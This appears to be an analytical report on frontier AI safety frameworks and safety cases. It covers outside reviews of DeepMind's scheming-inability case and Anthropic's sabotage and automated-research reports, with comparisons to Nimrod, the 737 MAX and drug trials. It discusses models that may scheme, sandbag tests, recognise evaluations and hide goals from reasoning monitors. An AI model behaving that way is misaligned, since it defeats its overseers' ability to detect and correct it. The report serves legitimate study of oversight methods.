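Meta's threshold is comparative. It depends on how far a model would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophic scenarios Meta has identified, in the wording METR recorded in December 2025. Meta promises to stop development if a model reaches the critical level and Meta cannot reduce the risk. The high and moderate levels depend on how much the model helps someone towards a scenario.

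The result can depend on what the model is compared with. Suppose a small group trying to make a biological weapon has a 1% chance of success with the tools of 2021, a 9% chance with a rival's model that is already on the market, and a 10% chance with a new model. The new model makes success ten times as likely as it was with the tools of 2021, but only a ninth more likely than with the rival's model. A developer using the second comparison could say that the new model doesn't uniquely enable anything.

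OpenAI's biology threshold measures how much a model helps a novice relative to the tools available in 2021, so a rival's release doesn't make the threshold harder to reach. If a company instead compares each model with the best one already available, small increases can add up. Ten releases that each raised the chance of success by a ninth of its previous value would take it from 9% to about 26%, although none of the ten would look important.

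A serious argument for Meta's approach is that holding back a model does little good if attackers can get the same help elsewhere, and it deprives everyone else of the benefits. Regulators accept this reasoning in some cases. Under the Code, a developer need not protect a model's weights from theft if a more capable model is already free to download. OpenAI also allows itself to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but it must first confirm this rigorously, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

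The word "uniquely" is particularly convenient for a company that releases weights, as Meta often has. Such a company can't rely on filters, so it needs an inability argument or something close to it. "Uniquely" lets it make that argument even about a dangerous model, as long as someone else has already released a comparable one. Meta's lower levels might still apply to the model, depending on how Meta measures the help a model gives. A fixed comparison, such as OpenAI's, would leave less to interpretation.

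### Declared limits and convenient omissions

Anthropic published its first full risk report in 2026, under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The 104-page report covers sabotage by the model, automated AI research, and both known and novel chemical and biological weapons. One critic complained that some risks were conspicuously missing and proposed that future reports include a section on risks not considered. In it, Anthropic would explain, sometimes in just a sentence or two, why it had left out each risk that appears in another major developer's safety plan or in the documents that developer publishes with its models.

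A short explanation of why the section on hacking is missing would help readers judge Anthropic's decision to leave it out. The company's earlier policy covered cyber operations, and it puts strong safeguards against hacking on its public models, so the omission doesn't mean that it ignores the danger. Anthropic may have decided that hacking was less likely to cause a catastrophe, or that other documents dealt with it.

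The obvious reply is that a safety case has to limit its scope. A developer can test a narrow claim about one kind of attacker and one kind of target, while a claim that a model is safe in every respect is nearly impossible to prove or refute. Authors with nothing to sell also keep their scope narrow. Goemans and colleagues wrote only about hacking, and Balesni and colleagues only about scheming. xAI's history also supports the reply, since its short 2025 list came with a number that outsiders could check.

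But a narrow argument can support only a narrow conclusion. Goemans and colleagues' hacking case was only one branch of a larger argument, and they didn't use it to approve a real release. A developer that releases a model based on three or four arguments implicitly claims that no risk outside them is serious enough to stop the release. Few companies are well placed to claim this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that most scored near zero on commitments to look for risks that nobody had identified.

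To declare a limit, a developer names the harm it is leaving out, gives a reason and tells readers where else it deals with that harm. It should apply the same reasoning to the harms it kept, and ideally give the reason before seeing how the product performs. It also helps to say what evidence would change the developer's mind. The Code similarly requires companies to tell regulators what conditions would invalidate their reasons for accepting a risk.

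OpenAI's removal of persuasion meets part of this standard. The company announced the change, explained it and listed the policies that would apply instead. It did not say what finding would lead it to restore persuasion, and it treated the indirect harms of self-improvement more seriously than those of persuasion. xAI did worse with Grok Code Fast 1, because it explained why the dishonesty limit didn't matter for a programming tool only after the tool had failed to meet it.

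## What have outside reviewers found in developers' arguments?

Few outsiders get to follow a developer's safety argument from its top-level claim down to its evidence. Four reviews published between October 2025 and May 2026 come close. One covers Google DeepMind's scheming case, and three cover arguments by Anthropic. The reviewers of Anthropic's arguments agreed that the risks were low, but thought some of Anthropic's evidence failed to show it. The reviewers of DeepMind's case found too many gaps in the argument for it to support such a high-stakes decision, but did not say whether the model was dangerous.

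### DeepMind's argument that Gemini could not scheme

In 2025, DeepMind made a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro based on two claims. The first is that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness. Stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing, and situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and the setting it runs in. The second claim is that Gemini lacks at least one of these abilities. If both claims are true, Gemini could not cause severe harm even if it had harmful goals.

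DeepMind supports the theory with published research and its own threat modelling, which covers sabotage of code, research and decisions. It bases the stealth requirement on an analogy with employees. Oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company or taking it over, so an AI system under similar oversight would need similar skill. For the second branch, DeepMind tested the model on proxy tasks.

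The second branch is easier to defend than the first because the model only has to lack one of the abilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tests justify 90% confidence that Gemini lacks the stealth and 90% confidence that it lacks the awareness. If errors in the two judgements are independent, DeepMind can be 99% confident that at least one ability is missing. If one flaw, such as the model underperforming on purpose, could spoil both sets of tests, the figure could be as low as 90%. The argument has no similar backup for its theory that severe harm requires both abilities. If DeepMind should be only 80% confident in that theory, the argument can't justify more than 80% confidence in its conclusion, however well the tests go.

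### How the reviewers worked

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (April 2026), examined this argument with Assurance 2.0, a method for writing and checking safety cases that comes from older safety-critical industries. Under this method, a safety case succeeds only if no credible doubt remains that could change its conclusion. Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four months of full-time work for one person. The team included experts in safety engineering, AI governance and AI model testing, though some members had never worked on a safety case.

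Each reviewer first read DeepMind's case alone and wrote down any doubts, so that the group would not settle on one opinion too early. The reviewers then examined the scope of the case and the logic of every step. They drew their own diagram of the system, worked out how it might cause harm, and weighed the evidence. Finally, they wrote three arguments against the case. DeepMind clarified its top-level claim before the project began and could comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise the reviewers relied on published documents.

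The reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to counter the confirmation bias of the people who wrote the case. Bloomfield also helped to create Assurance 2.0, so he had a professional interest in showing that it works. This doesn't make any of the findings wrong, but a team with this approach was unlikely to spend much time looking for places where DeepMind had been too cautious.

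### A claim with missing definitions

The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind's safety case had informed a release or was only research. DeepMind had cited it in the model card, the summary of safety information that it published for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But in its safety framework, the company described its approach to misalignment as exploratory. The reviewers listed 14 purposes that DeepMind might have had, ranging from supporting a deployment decision to heading off regulation. They chose to judge the case by the standards for a release decision, which would be too harsh if DeepMind had meant it as research.

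DeepMind had also left "severe harm" undefined, having argued in another paper that society should decide the exact threshold. The reviewers answered that society has not decided, so a developer must at least say which harms its argument covers. To continue, they defined severe harm themselves as more than $1 billion of losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

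DeepMind said its safety case applied to "internal deployment", without saying whether this meant DeepMind alone or all of Google. Google has about 185,000 employees and runs Android, Chrome, Search and Gmail. A model that helps write software for billions of devices could do far more damage than one that assists a research team. The reviewers therefore could not judge how strong the evidence had to be.

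It was also unclear what the system included. The reviewers' diagram of a realistic deployment has 11 components, including the language model, memory, access to tools, safety monitors and the people who can intervene. By their account, DeepMind tested only the language model. The other components can change what the model can do. For example, a model can learn a lot about where it is running from instructions and stored notes, so it needs less ability to work this out itself.

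It was also unclear how long the argument would stay true. DeepMind expected it to hold for immediate successors to the model within four months, but gave no measurable sign of when it would stop holding. The reviewers pointed out that situational awareness makes an AI agent more useful, as do the planning and creativity that stealth requires. DeepMind therefore had commercial reasons to build the abilities whose absence was supposed to make its model safe. Improving the product weakens an inability argument like this one, even if everyone involved is honest.

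### Two accidents as counter-examples

DeepMind's theory includes the claim that people under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm, so the reviewers looked for cases where they had. On 19 July 2024, the security firm CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, causing losses of more than $460 million. In both cases, ordinary checks failed to stop a bad change from reaching an important system, with no stealth required.

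CrowdStrike is the better example because Knight Capital's losses were less than half the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both events were accidents, while most of DeepMind's paper concerns deliberate scheming. A saboteur could make the same kind of change on purpose, but would need some stealth to get it past review. The CrowdStrike example therefore contradicts DeepMind's broad claim about human oversight and suggests that "top human-level" stealth is too high a requirement. It doesn't show that a scheming model would need no stealth.

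The reviewers found little evidence for the theory in DeepMind's paper either. DeepMind described its support for the claim about oversight as "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph containing the analogy with employees. For the claim about awareness, DeepMind cited expert consensus. The reviewers thought its sources showed that awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety, but not that a model needs at least "basic" awareness to cause severe harm.

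DeepMind's choice of thresholds doesn't consistently favour its product. A developer can more easily show that its model lacks an ability if the theory requires a high level of that ability. DeepMind set a high threshold for stealth, which helped its case, but required only basic awareness, which made the case harder to prove. A company that cared only about passing would probably have set both thresholds high.

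### What the tests could confirm

The reviewers weighed the test results by asking whether each one would be more likely if DeepMind's claim were true than if it were false. The answer depends heavily on how much the claim covers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that models without great stealth fail a set of tests 95% of the time, while models with it fail 10% of the time. If a model fails, someone who started at 50% should now be about 90% confident that it lacks the ability.

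Now suppose the claim is about stealth in actual use, where the model has tools, memory and many chances to act. A model that would be stealthy under those conditions might still fail the simpler tests 60% of the time. The same failure on the same tests now justifies only about 61% confidence.

The reviewers gave no numbers of their own because they thought these would be too subjective. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini lacked top-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak support for the same claim about deployment. They reached the same verdict on situational awareness. They admitted that the exercise was more useful for making them examine the evidence closely than for the ratings it produced.

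### Counter-cases

Reviewers often respond to a safety case with a list of defeaters, or reasons to doubt its argument. A counter-case combines these doubts into a structured argument that the safety case does not justify its conclusion, but it doesn't have to show that the system is dangerous. Barrett and colleagues first listed possible arguments, then developed the three most promising in the same format of claims and evidence that engineers use for safety cases. This format makes critics state their claims precisely, so the developer can answer them point by point.

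In one counter-case, reviewers criticised DeepMind's reliance on tests. They argued that DeepMind had not shown that the model was performing as well as it could, that the awareness tests covered a narrow range, and that the stealth tests overlapped more than a reader would expect from their number. Their more basic objection was that the tests recorded behaviour on particular tasks, while DeepMind claimed that the model lacked an ability altogether. They concluded that such tests can't by themselves justify a high-stakes deployment when nobody understands the system's inner workings.

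Another counter-case concerns the reliance on human oversight and draws partly on doubts DeepMind itself had raised. DeepMind had not specified what its oversight consisted of in practice. The comparison with employees is also weak, because AI systems work much faster and on a much larger scale, and copies of one model may all fail in the same way at once. AI systems can produce more work than people can check, and the people checking it may trust the system too much, hurry, or stop paying attention after too many false alarms.

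The third disputes the idea that testing the product alone can justify deployment. DeepMind provided evidence only about the model, whereas firms in aviation, nuclear power, car-making and medical devices must also provide evidence about their processes and organisation.

The objection about oversight is the most damaging to DeepMind, because the company chose to rely on its oversight and could have described it. The other two objections would apply to almost any inability argument that rests on tests of a finished model. For example, they would be serious objections to the hacking template by Goemans and colleagues if a developer used it alone to justify a high-stakes release. They are therefore better evidence about the limits of inability arguments than about DeepMind's motives.

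Reviewers who write a counter-case also choose what to include, and a determined critic could write one against a good safety case. The method works best when the developer can reply and the reviewers can respond in turn. This review stopped after one round. The reviewers said that with closer contact they might have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information, instead of spending weeks reconstructing it.

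Barrett and colleagues wrote that the gaps "reflect the current state of the field". They did not accuse DeepMind of bias, and they praised the company for setting out its argument clearly, admitting some of its weaknesses and publishing its tests.

### Anthropic's survey of 16 employees

DeepMind may never have used its safety case to make a decision, but Anthropic's argument about automated research helped determine whether Claude Opus 4.6 needed stricter safeguards. Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from AI automating research as "very low" in its February *Risk Report* (2026).

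Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was not close to being able to do everything research requires. The company focused on AI research, which it understood best and treated as an early indicator for other fields. It reasoned that a model that could not yet replace an entry-level AI researcher was unlikely to be automating dangerous research elsewhere. Most of its research tests were saturated, so it relied mainly on its survey of 16 employees.

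METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines that survey in detail. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", which covered both a 40% chance and a one-in-a-thousand chance. Anthropic could have received 16 answers of 40% and still have reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold.

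Eleven of the 16 employees initially chose the lowest answer. Anthropic messaged the other five directly to clarify what they had meant. It later explained that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic wrote in the Risk Report that "none of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined". But one of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. METR thought an accurate summary would have been that 15 employees put the chance below 50% and one did not answer.

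METR also worried that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. It saw no sign that Anthropic had pressed anyone strongly, but it read only summaries of the conversations.

Following up only the alarming answers can distort a survey even when nobody feels pressure. Suppose 4 of the 16 employees think the model will probably meet the threshold, 12 do not, and a quarter of each group misreads the question. Three of the 12 then give an alarming answer by mistake, and one of the 4 gives a reassuring answer by mistake. Anthropic contacts the six people who gave alarming answers, and three correct themselves. Nobody contacts the person who gave a reassuring answer by mistake, so the final count is three instead of four.

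This kind of distortion has limits, since three employees in the example are still alarmed after honest follow-ups. If Anthropic's summaries of the real conversations are accurate, at least four of the five employees did not hold the alarming view once the question was clear. The views of the fifth, and of the 11 whom Anthropic did not ask to explain their answers, remain uncertain.

The survey's wording may also have influenced employees. Anthropic told them at the top of the survey that their answers would help it rule its fourth safety level in or out. It placed the crucial question in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR considered these problems and the small number of participants minor. It was more worried that employees might be bad at judging how much AI could do, as people had been in METR's earlier experiments on programmers' productivity.

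METR also found two gaps in the argument around the survey. First, Anthropic gave no explicit reason for treating AI research as an early indicator for fields such as biology or hacking. METR thought Anthropic was probably right about this but should have argued for it. Second, Anthropic considered only full automation. AI progress could still accelerate enormously if AI carried out every experiment and people only chose the direction, so Anthropic could have been right that Opus 4.6 couldn't replace a researcher and still have missed part of the danger.

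Anthropic's wording was also inconsistent. It said in the section METR reviewed that Opus 4.6 was "not at (or very close to)" the point of full automation, but in the summary at the front, which more people will read, it said the model was "far from" that point.

### METR agreed with the conclusion anyway

METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model was automating an important field of research. METR (2026) said that if it had only had the evidence in the Risk Report, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion.

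Some of METR's evidence came from the months of harmless use after Anthropic released the model, and a developer can't have that evidence when it decides to release. Anthropic's conclusion may have been correct, but METR's agreement in April does not show that Anthropic had good enough grounds for it in February.

Anthropic had better evidence than it published. It privately gave METR more detail about how its staff used the model, how the model scored on a general index of capability, and what mistakes the model typically made. METR thought this information made a low risk more likely, but it still needed the outside evidence to conclude that the risk was very low.

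METR's severity ratings can make Anthropic's argument look stronger than it was. METR calls a problem "critical" only if it is likely to change the main conclusion, so a poorly supported argument receives no critical ratings if its conclusion is correct. METR said that without outside evidence, it would have asked Anthropic for much more information and would have rated some problems critical if Anthropic had not supplied enough.

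METR sent Anthropic two versions of the review on 27 April. The original covers the Risk Report as Anthropic had written it, and the updated version takes account of corrections that METR expected. The updated version omits two complaints from the main text. The first is about the missing answer, which METR had rated as a significant problem. The second is that Anthropic left out the word "modest" when it described the improvements in the survey question, so readers might think that employees had ruled out what the model could do with much larger improvements. METR published both versions, under terms that gave Anthropic a veto, and recommends the original.

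The updated version gives a more favourable picture of how Anthropic presented its evidence. METR says in the summary that it had no issues with the presentation, and mentions the missing answer only in a footnote and the appendix. The other criticisms of the survey are the same in both versions.

Other outsiders also noticed the survey's weakness. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in his post *Claude Opus 4.6*, reacted to Anthropic's reliance on it with "Yikes". But like METR, he agreed with the decision itself, and he thought every other developer had a worse system.

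### Sabotage reports

METR had already reviewed two of Anthropic's arguments about sabotage and reached a similar verdict. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covers Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, METR agreed that the risk was low for all nine routes to harm that Anthropic had considered. It only "mostly" agreed with two of Anthropic's three main supporting claims, which were that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks and that it was unlikely to have stable, dangerous goals. METR thought a model might act on bad goals without writing them down in its reasoning, where monitors would look for them.

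An earlier draft of this review listed 17 minor and 6 significant problems, and the final version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Anthropic fixed some of the problems in the meantime and explained others. Anthropic (2025) did not accept every criticism, but said it had substantially revised its threat models after working with METR and its own internal reviewers, and had changed its training to make the models' reasoning easier to monitor.

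By March 2026, METR had more doubts. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Opus 4.6, METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but it fully agreed about only five of the eight routes to harm and mostly agreed about the other three. It was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the company's tests. The model might have recognised some tests and behaved better as a result. METR had also seen minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, which suggested there could be more.

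METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had little evidence about the upper limit of what Opus 4.6 could do by itself. The main evidence was again a small survey of employees, so one weak survey supported two of Anthropic's safety arguments, one about automated research and one about sabotage. METR again said it would have been less confident without the weeks of public use since the release.

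### Do the errors make the models look safer?

The table lists ten problems in these documents and shows the effect of each on how safe the model appears.

| Problem | Developer | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a missing answer as a "no" | Anthropic | Safer |
| Followed up only the alarming answers | Anthropic | Safer |
| Left out the word "modest" | Anthropic | Safer |
| Considered only full automation | Anthropic | Safer |
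| Used stronger wording in the summary | Anthropic | Safer |
| Kept some reassuring details private | Anthropic | More dangerous |
| Reported a concealment score that was probably too high | Anthropic | More dangerous |
| Assumed that severe harm requires expert stealth | DeepMind | Safer |
| Tested the model without the rest of the system | DeepMind | Safer |
| Left "severe harm" undefined | DeepMind | Unclear |

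The concealment score comes from a test of how well Opus 4.6 could hide unwanted actions. Anthropic told METR that the test had flaws and that the model would probably do worse than the published result. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried about undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

Seven of the nine problems with a clear direction made a model look safer. If errors were equally likely to go either way, seven or more out of nine would favour the product about 9% of the time, so the count is weak evidence that errors tend to favour the product. The count also depends on how one divides the problems, several of which concern the same survey.

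The count is even weaker because neither group of reviewers was looking for excessive caution. Barrett and colleagues were trying to show that DeepMind's system was unsafe, and METR was asking whether Anthropic's evidence justified a claim of low risk.

Anthropic checked the answers that could have led to stricter safeguards and accepted the others. This selective follow-up is better evidence than the count, because the difference cannot be a result of a reviewer's method.

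### Commercial motives or immature methods?

Any safety case author, even one with no product to sell, would face some of these problems. Nobody has a reliable way to prove that a model is not underperforming on purpose, or to stop it from recognising when it is being tested. Such an author would also have had to replace the research tests that had become too easy for Anthropic's models.

The flaws in the survey are harder to blame on immature science. Anthropic could have added an answer for "below 1%", worded the questions neutrally and contacted a few of the employees who gave reassuring answers. METR recommended the first two changes, and all three would have taken very little effort. The employees who ran the survey may have lacked experience or time, and people naturally query surprising answers. But people who expect the model to pass are more likely to be surprised by a worrying answer,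 so motivated reasoning may also have contributed.

There is little sign of deliberate deception. Anthropic disclosed the five different answers in the document it published with the model. It gave METR the survey questions and told METR about the missing answer, which METR might otherwise never have discovered. It also withheld details that would have strengthened its argument, which a company selecting evidence to look good would have included.

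METR's agreement with Anthropic's conclusions is some evidence that commercial pressure did not lead the company to the wrong answer. METR, which has since assessed several developers' AI agents in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), had access to much of Anthropic's private evidence and had no model of its own to sell. But Anthropic called the risk of automated research "very low" on evidence that METR considered insufficient, even with the private details. A developer under commercial pressure would probably accept weaker evidence than METR did, but so would an author who already knew the model well and found the conclusion obvious.

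Anthropic's later ratings suggest that it doesn't always choose the most reassuring answer. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". By then it also rated the risk from automated research "low", according to the investment platform Webull (2026), and had become less confident in its assessment because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in its models. The models had improved since February, so the new ratings do not show that the old ones were wrong.

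All four reviews cover developers that showed their reasoning. Barrett and colleagues considered DeepMind's case unusually explicit compared with most public justifications for releasing a frontier model, and this openness allowed them to find so many faults in it. A short assurance that the model was safe would have given them much less to criticise.

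## What happened in other industries where firms made their own safety arguments?

Aircraft makers and drug companies have argued for the safety of their own products for decades, so their record is much longer than AI developers'. Two air disasters show how a convenient assumption can pass several layers of checking. But inquiries usually follow disasters, so they can't show how often companies' own safety arguments are wrong. Drug trials give better evidence of that, because researchers can compare hundreds of manufacturer-funded trials with trials funded by others.

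### The Nimrod fire

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel most likely overflowed during refuelling and reached a hot-air duct in a part of the fuselage with no automatic fire suppression. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, investigated the loss for the British government in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

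The Nimrod's safety case took nearly four years to write. BAE Systems, the successor to the aircraft's original manufacturers, carried out the first two phases. A Ministry of Defence team carried out the third, and the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. According to the review's executive summary, BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The fatal hazard, a fire caused by the hot duct, was in both groups.

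At handover meetings in 2004, BAE deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards it had left in this state. The ministry's team failed to read BAE's reports carefully, and later classified the fire hazard as "Tolerable". QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of the reports. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss.

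Haddon-Cave traced the failure to a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was less reassuring than it looked because the RAF had begun using the aircraft much more heavily, its parts were ageing, and engineers had come to treat fuel leaks as normal. In November 2004, while the safety case was still unfinished, a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

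BAE's commercial motive was unusual because it was selling the safety case, not the aircraft, which the RAF had owned since 1969. The safety case cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review that the London Review of Books printed in *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE therefore had an interest in declaring the job finished. The ministry wanted to keep an old aircraft flying while its logistics organisation tried to cut costs by 20% in five years. The author, customer and adviser all had an easier time if nobody reopened the question of whether the aircraft was safe. Nimrod is therefore better evidence that authors and reviewers can share a mistaken assumption than that sellers exaggerate.

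Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, listed a dozen faults in military safety cases generally. Their writers argued that a platform was safe instead of examining why it might not be, and tended to give the answer the customer or designer wanted. They gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Auditors focused more on whether the writer had followed the process than on whether the argument was good. The people who flew and maintained the Nimrods had no part in writing the aircraft's safety case, and very few knew it existed.

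Haddon-Cave also recommended a list of safety-case traps by Tim Kelly, a researcher at the University of York. One is the "apologetic" safety case, in which the author explains away an awkward fact because redesigning the product would cost too much. xAI's belated explanation of why its dishonesty limit didn't matter for Grok Code Fast 1 has the same form.

Lord Cullen, a judge who investigated the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, had heard similar complaints about the railways several years earlier. One former railway inspector told him that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

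### The Boeing 737 MAX

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft against detailed rules, so Boeing did not write a safety case for the 737 MAX. The FAA lets approved employees of the manufacturer carry out many of the checks on its behalf. Boeing still had to judge how dangerous each possible failure would be, and those judgements determined how strictly the rules applied.

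The most important judgement concerned MCAS, flight-control software that could push the aircraft's nose down without pilot input. It relied on a single sensor that measured the angle of the wing to the oncoming air. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings from this sensor activated MCAS repeatedly, and two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people (Levin, 2020, *Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says*, Bloomberg).

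American rules sort failures by severity. Engineers must show that a "catastrophic" failure will happen less than about once in a billion flight hours, and that no single fault can cause it. For a "major" failure, the limit is about once in 100,000 hours, and a single fault may cause it. Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, which allowed the software to rely on one sensor.

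That rating depended on the pilots. Boeing reasoned that they would recognise and correct the problem, and federal guidance assumed that they would respond within four seconds. But *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012. The pilot described the result as "catastrophic". Boeing did not give this finding to the FAA.

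The simulator tests were also easier than the real emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, found in 2019 that Boeing had simulated the unwanted nose-down movement without the sensor failure that might cause it. In both crashes, the faulty sensor also set off several warnings, and the pilots had to work out which mattered. In safety-case terms, Boeing used a proxy task that left out much of what made the real task hard.

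Boeing had strong commercial reasons to treat MCAS as unimportant. It was under pressure to compete with Airbus's A320neo, and airlines wanted an aircraft that their existing 737 pilots could fly without new simulator training. The House committee's staff found that Boeing had agreed to cut Southwest Airlines' price by $1 million per aircraft if the training was required. In 2013, Boeing employees noted that presenting MCAS as a new function could lead to more certification work and training. They decided to describe it outside the company as an extension of an existing system, and an employee authorised to represent the FAA agreed.

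Boeing also persuaded the FAA to let it leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so it was relying on a fast response from pilots who did not know the system existed. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists this among the faulty assumptions the committee identified.

An international panel of regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, examined the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 at the FAA's request. It found that Boeing had never presented MCAS, an automated flight-control function, to the FAA as one complete function, and had not updated some of its documents as the design changed. During development, Boeing had increased how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail in one activation from about 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees. The panel concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess independently whether Boeing's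 checks were adequate.

The majority party's staff wrote the committee's report with hindsight. But the technical panel, which had no party interest, also criticised the assumptions about pilots and the FAA's limited involvement. The House staff went further and accused Boeing of concealment. The 737 MAX therefore involved some deliberate selection of evidence, as well as assumptions that Boeing's engineers may sincerely have believed.

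The Boeing case also suggests that detailed rules don't always remove the author's freedom. The rule against single faults was clear and strict, but Boeing avoided it by classifying the failure as one to which the rule didn't apply.

### Drug companies choose the comparison

Drug companies usually design and pay for the trials of their own products. Regulators and journals then review the results. Because companies publish so many trials, researchers can measure the effect of sponsorship instead of inferring it from a few disasters.

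*Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 42 reports of trials that directly compared schizophrenia drugs, including the three rivals in its title. Drug companies sponsored 33 of the trials, and in 90% of those the overall result favoured the sponsor's drug.

These results can't all come from fully reported trials that measure the same thing fairly. If two companies each ran ten such trials comparing their drugs, and one drug was clearly better, its maker would win all ten of its trials and the other company would lose all ten. Sponsors would then win about half the time. For sponsors to win 90% of the time, companies must be making different choices in their trials or reporting selectively.

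Heres and colleagues found possible sources of bias in the doses, the choice of patients, the statistics and the wording of the reports. A company can make a rival drug look ineffective by giving too little of it, or unpleasant to take by raising the dose too quickly. It can also choose the measure of success, so if one drug calms patients faster and the other causes less weight gain, each maker can design a trial around the measure on which its own drug really does better. The prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model does much the same when choosing which investigation to run.

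Companies can also choose what counts as success. In a non-inferiority trial, a company tries to show that its drug is not worse than an existing one by more than a fixed margin. Such trials are legitimate, since a slightly less effective drug may be cheaper or safer. But the result can depend on the margin. Suppose 80% of 1,000 patients recover on the old drug and 76% of another 1,000 recover on the new one. The 95% confidence interval for the shortfall runs from about 0.4 to 7.6 percentage points. The new drug fails if the margin is five points but passes if it is ten, even though the trial also provides good evidence that the new drug is worse.

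In *Head-to-Head Randomized Trials Are Mostly Industry Sponsored and Almost Always Favor the Industry Sponsor*, Flacco and colleagues (2015) examined 319 trials from 2011 that compared treatments directly. Companies had funded 182 of them. Of the 57 company-funded trials designed to show non-inferiority or equivalence, 55 (96.5%) produced the result the sponsor wanted. Across all 319 trials, the odds of a favourable result were 2.8 times as high with industry funding (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Only three of the company-funded trials involved truly opposed companies.

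A high success rate doesn't by itself prove bias. Companies spend years on smaller studies and drop drugs that seem likely to fail before paying for a large trial, so most of a sensible company's large trials should succeed. This explanation works less well for the schizophrenia drugs, because two rivals comparing the same pair of drugs can't both have the better one.

The Cochrane review *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017) gives the broadest estimate, combining 75 papers. Studies with industry sponsors were 1.27 times as likely as independent studies to report favourable results on whether a treatment worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37). At that ratio, if half of independent studies reported favourable results, about 64% of sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions. The estimate for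 reported harms was too uncertain to show a difference.

Lundh and colleagues also found that the sponsored studies were about as good as the others on the usual measures of quality, and more often did enough to keep patients and doctors from knowing who received which drug. Those measures therefore could not explain why sponsored studies had more favourable results. A reviewer who only checks whether a company ran its test properly may miss bias from the choice of test, selective publication or the company's interpretation of the results.

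### Leveson's objection to safety cases

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made the best-known attack on safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She objects mainly to the method's goal. Because of confirmation bias, even an honest author who sets out to show that a system is safe tends to favour evidence that it is.

She proposes reversing the goal, so that the safety analyst tries to show that the system is unsafe. She thinks this is where an analyst adds most, because engineers already try to build safe systems and to convince themselves that they have succeeded. The analyst starts from an accident and works backwards to whatever could cause it. For the Nimrod, the analyst would ask how a fire could start in each part of the fuselage, and would notice that one part had a possible fuel leak and a very hot duct but no fire suppression. For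 MCAS, the analyst would ask how the software could crash the aircraft, and would soon find that a failed sensor and a confused crew could lead to a crash.

Leveson also worried about a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees spend so much time writing elaborate arguments that a system is safe that they have little left for making it safe. She described it in testimony to the US Senate in 2011, which the MIT Energy Initiative hosts as *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*.

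Reviewers may not correct the author's bias either. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a post to a safety engineers' mailing list, the writer (apparently Leveson) says that reviewers suffer from the same confirmation bias as authors. The writer also thinks that safety cases demand unrealistic expertise from regulators, who must evaluate a different argument each time. On this view, regulators would do better to enforce fixed rules based on past accidents.

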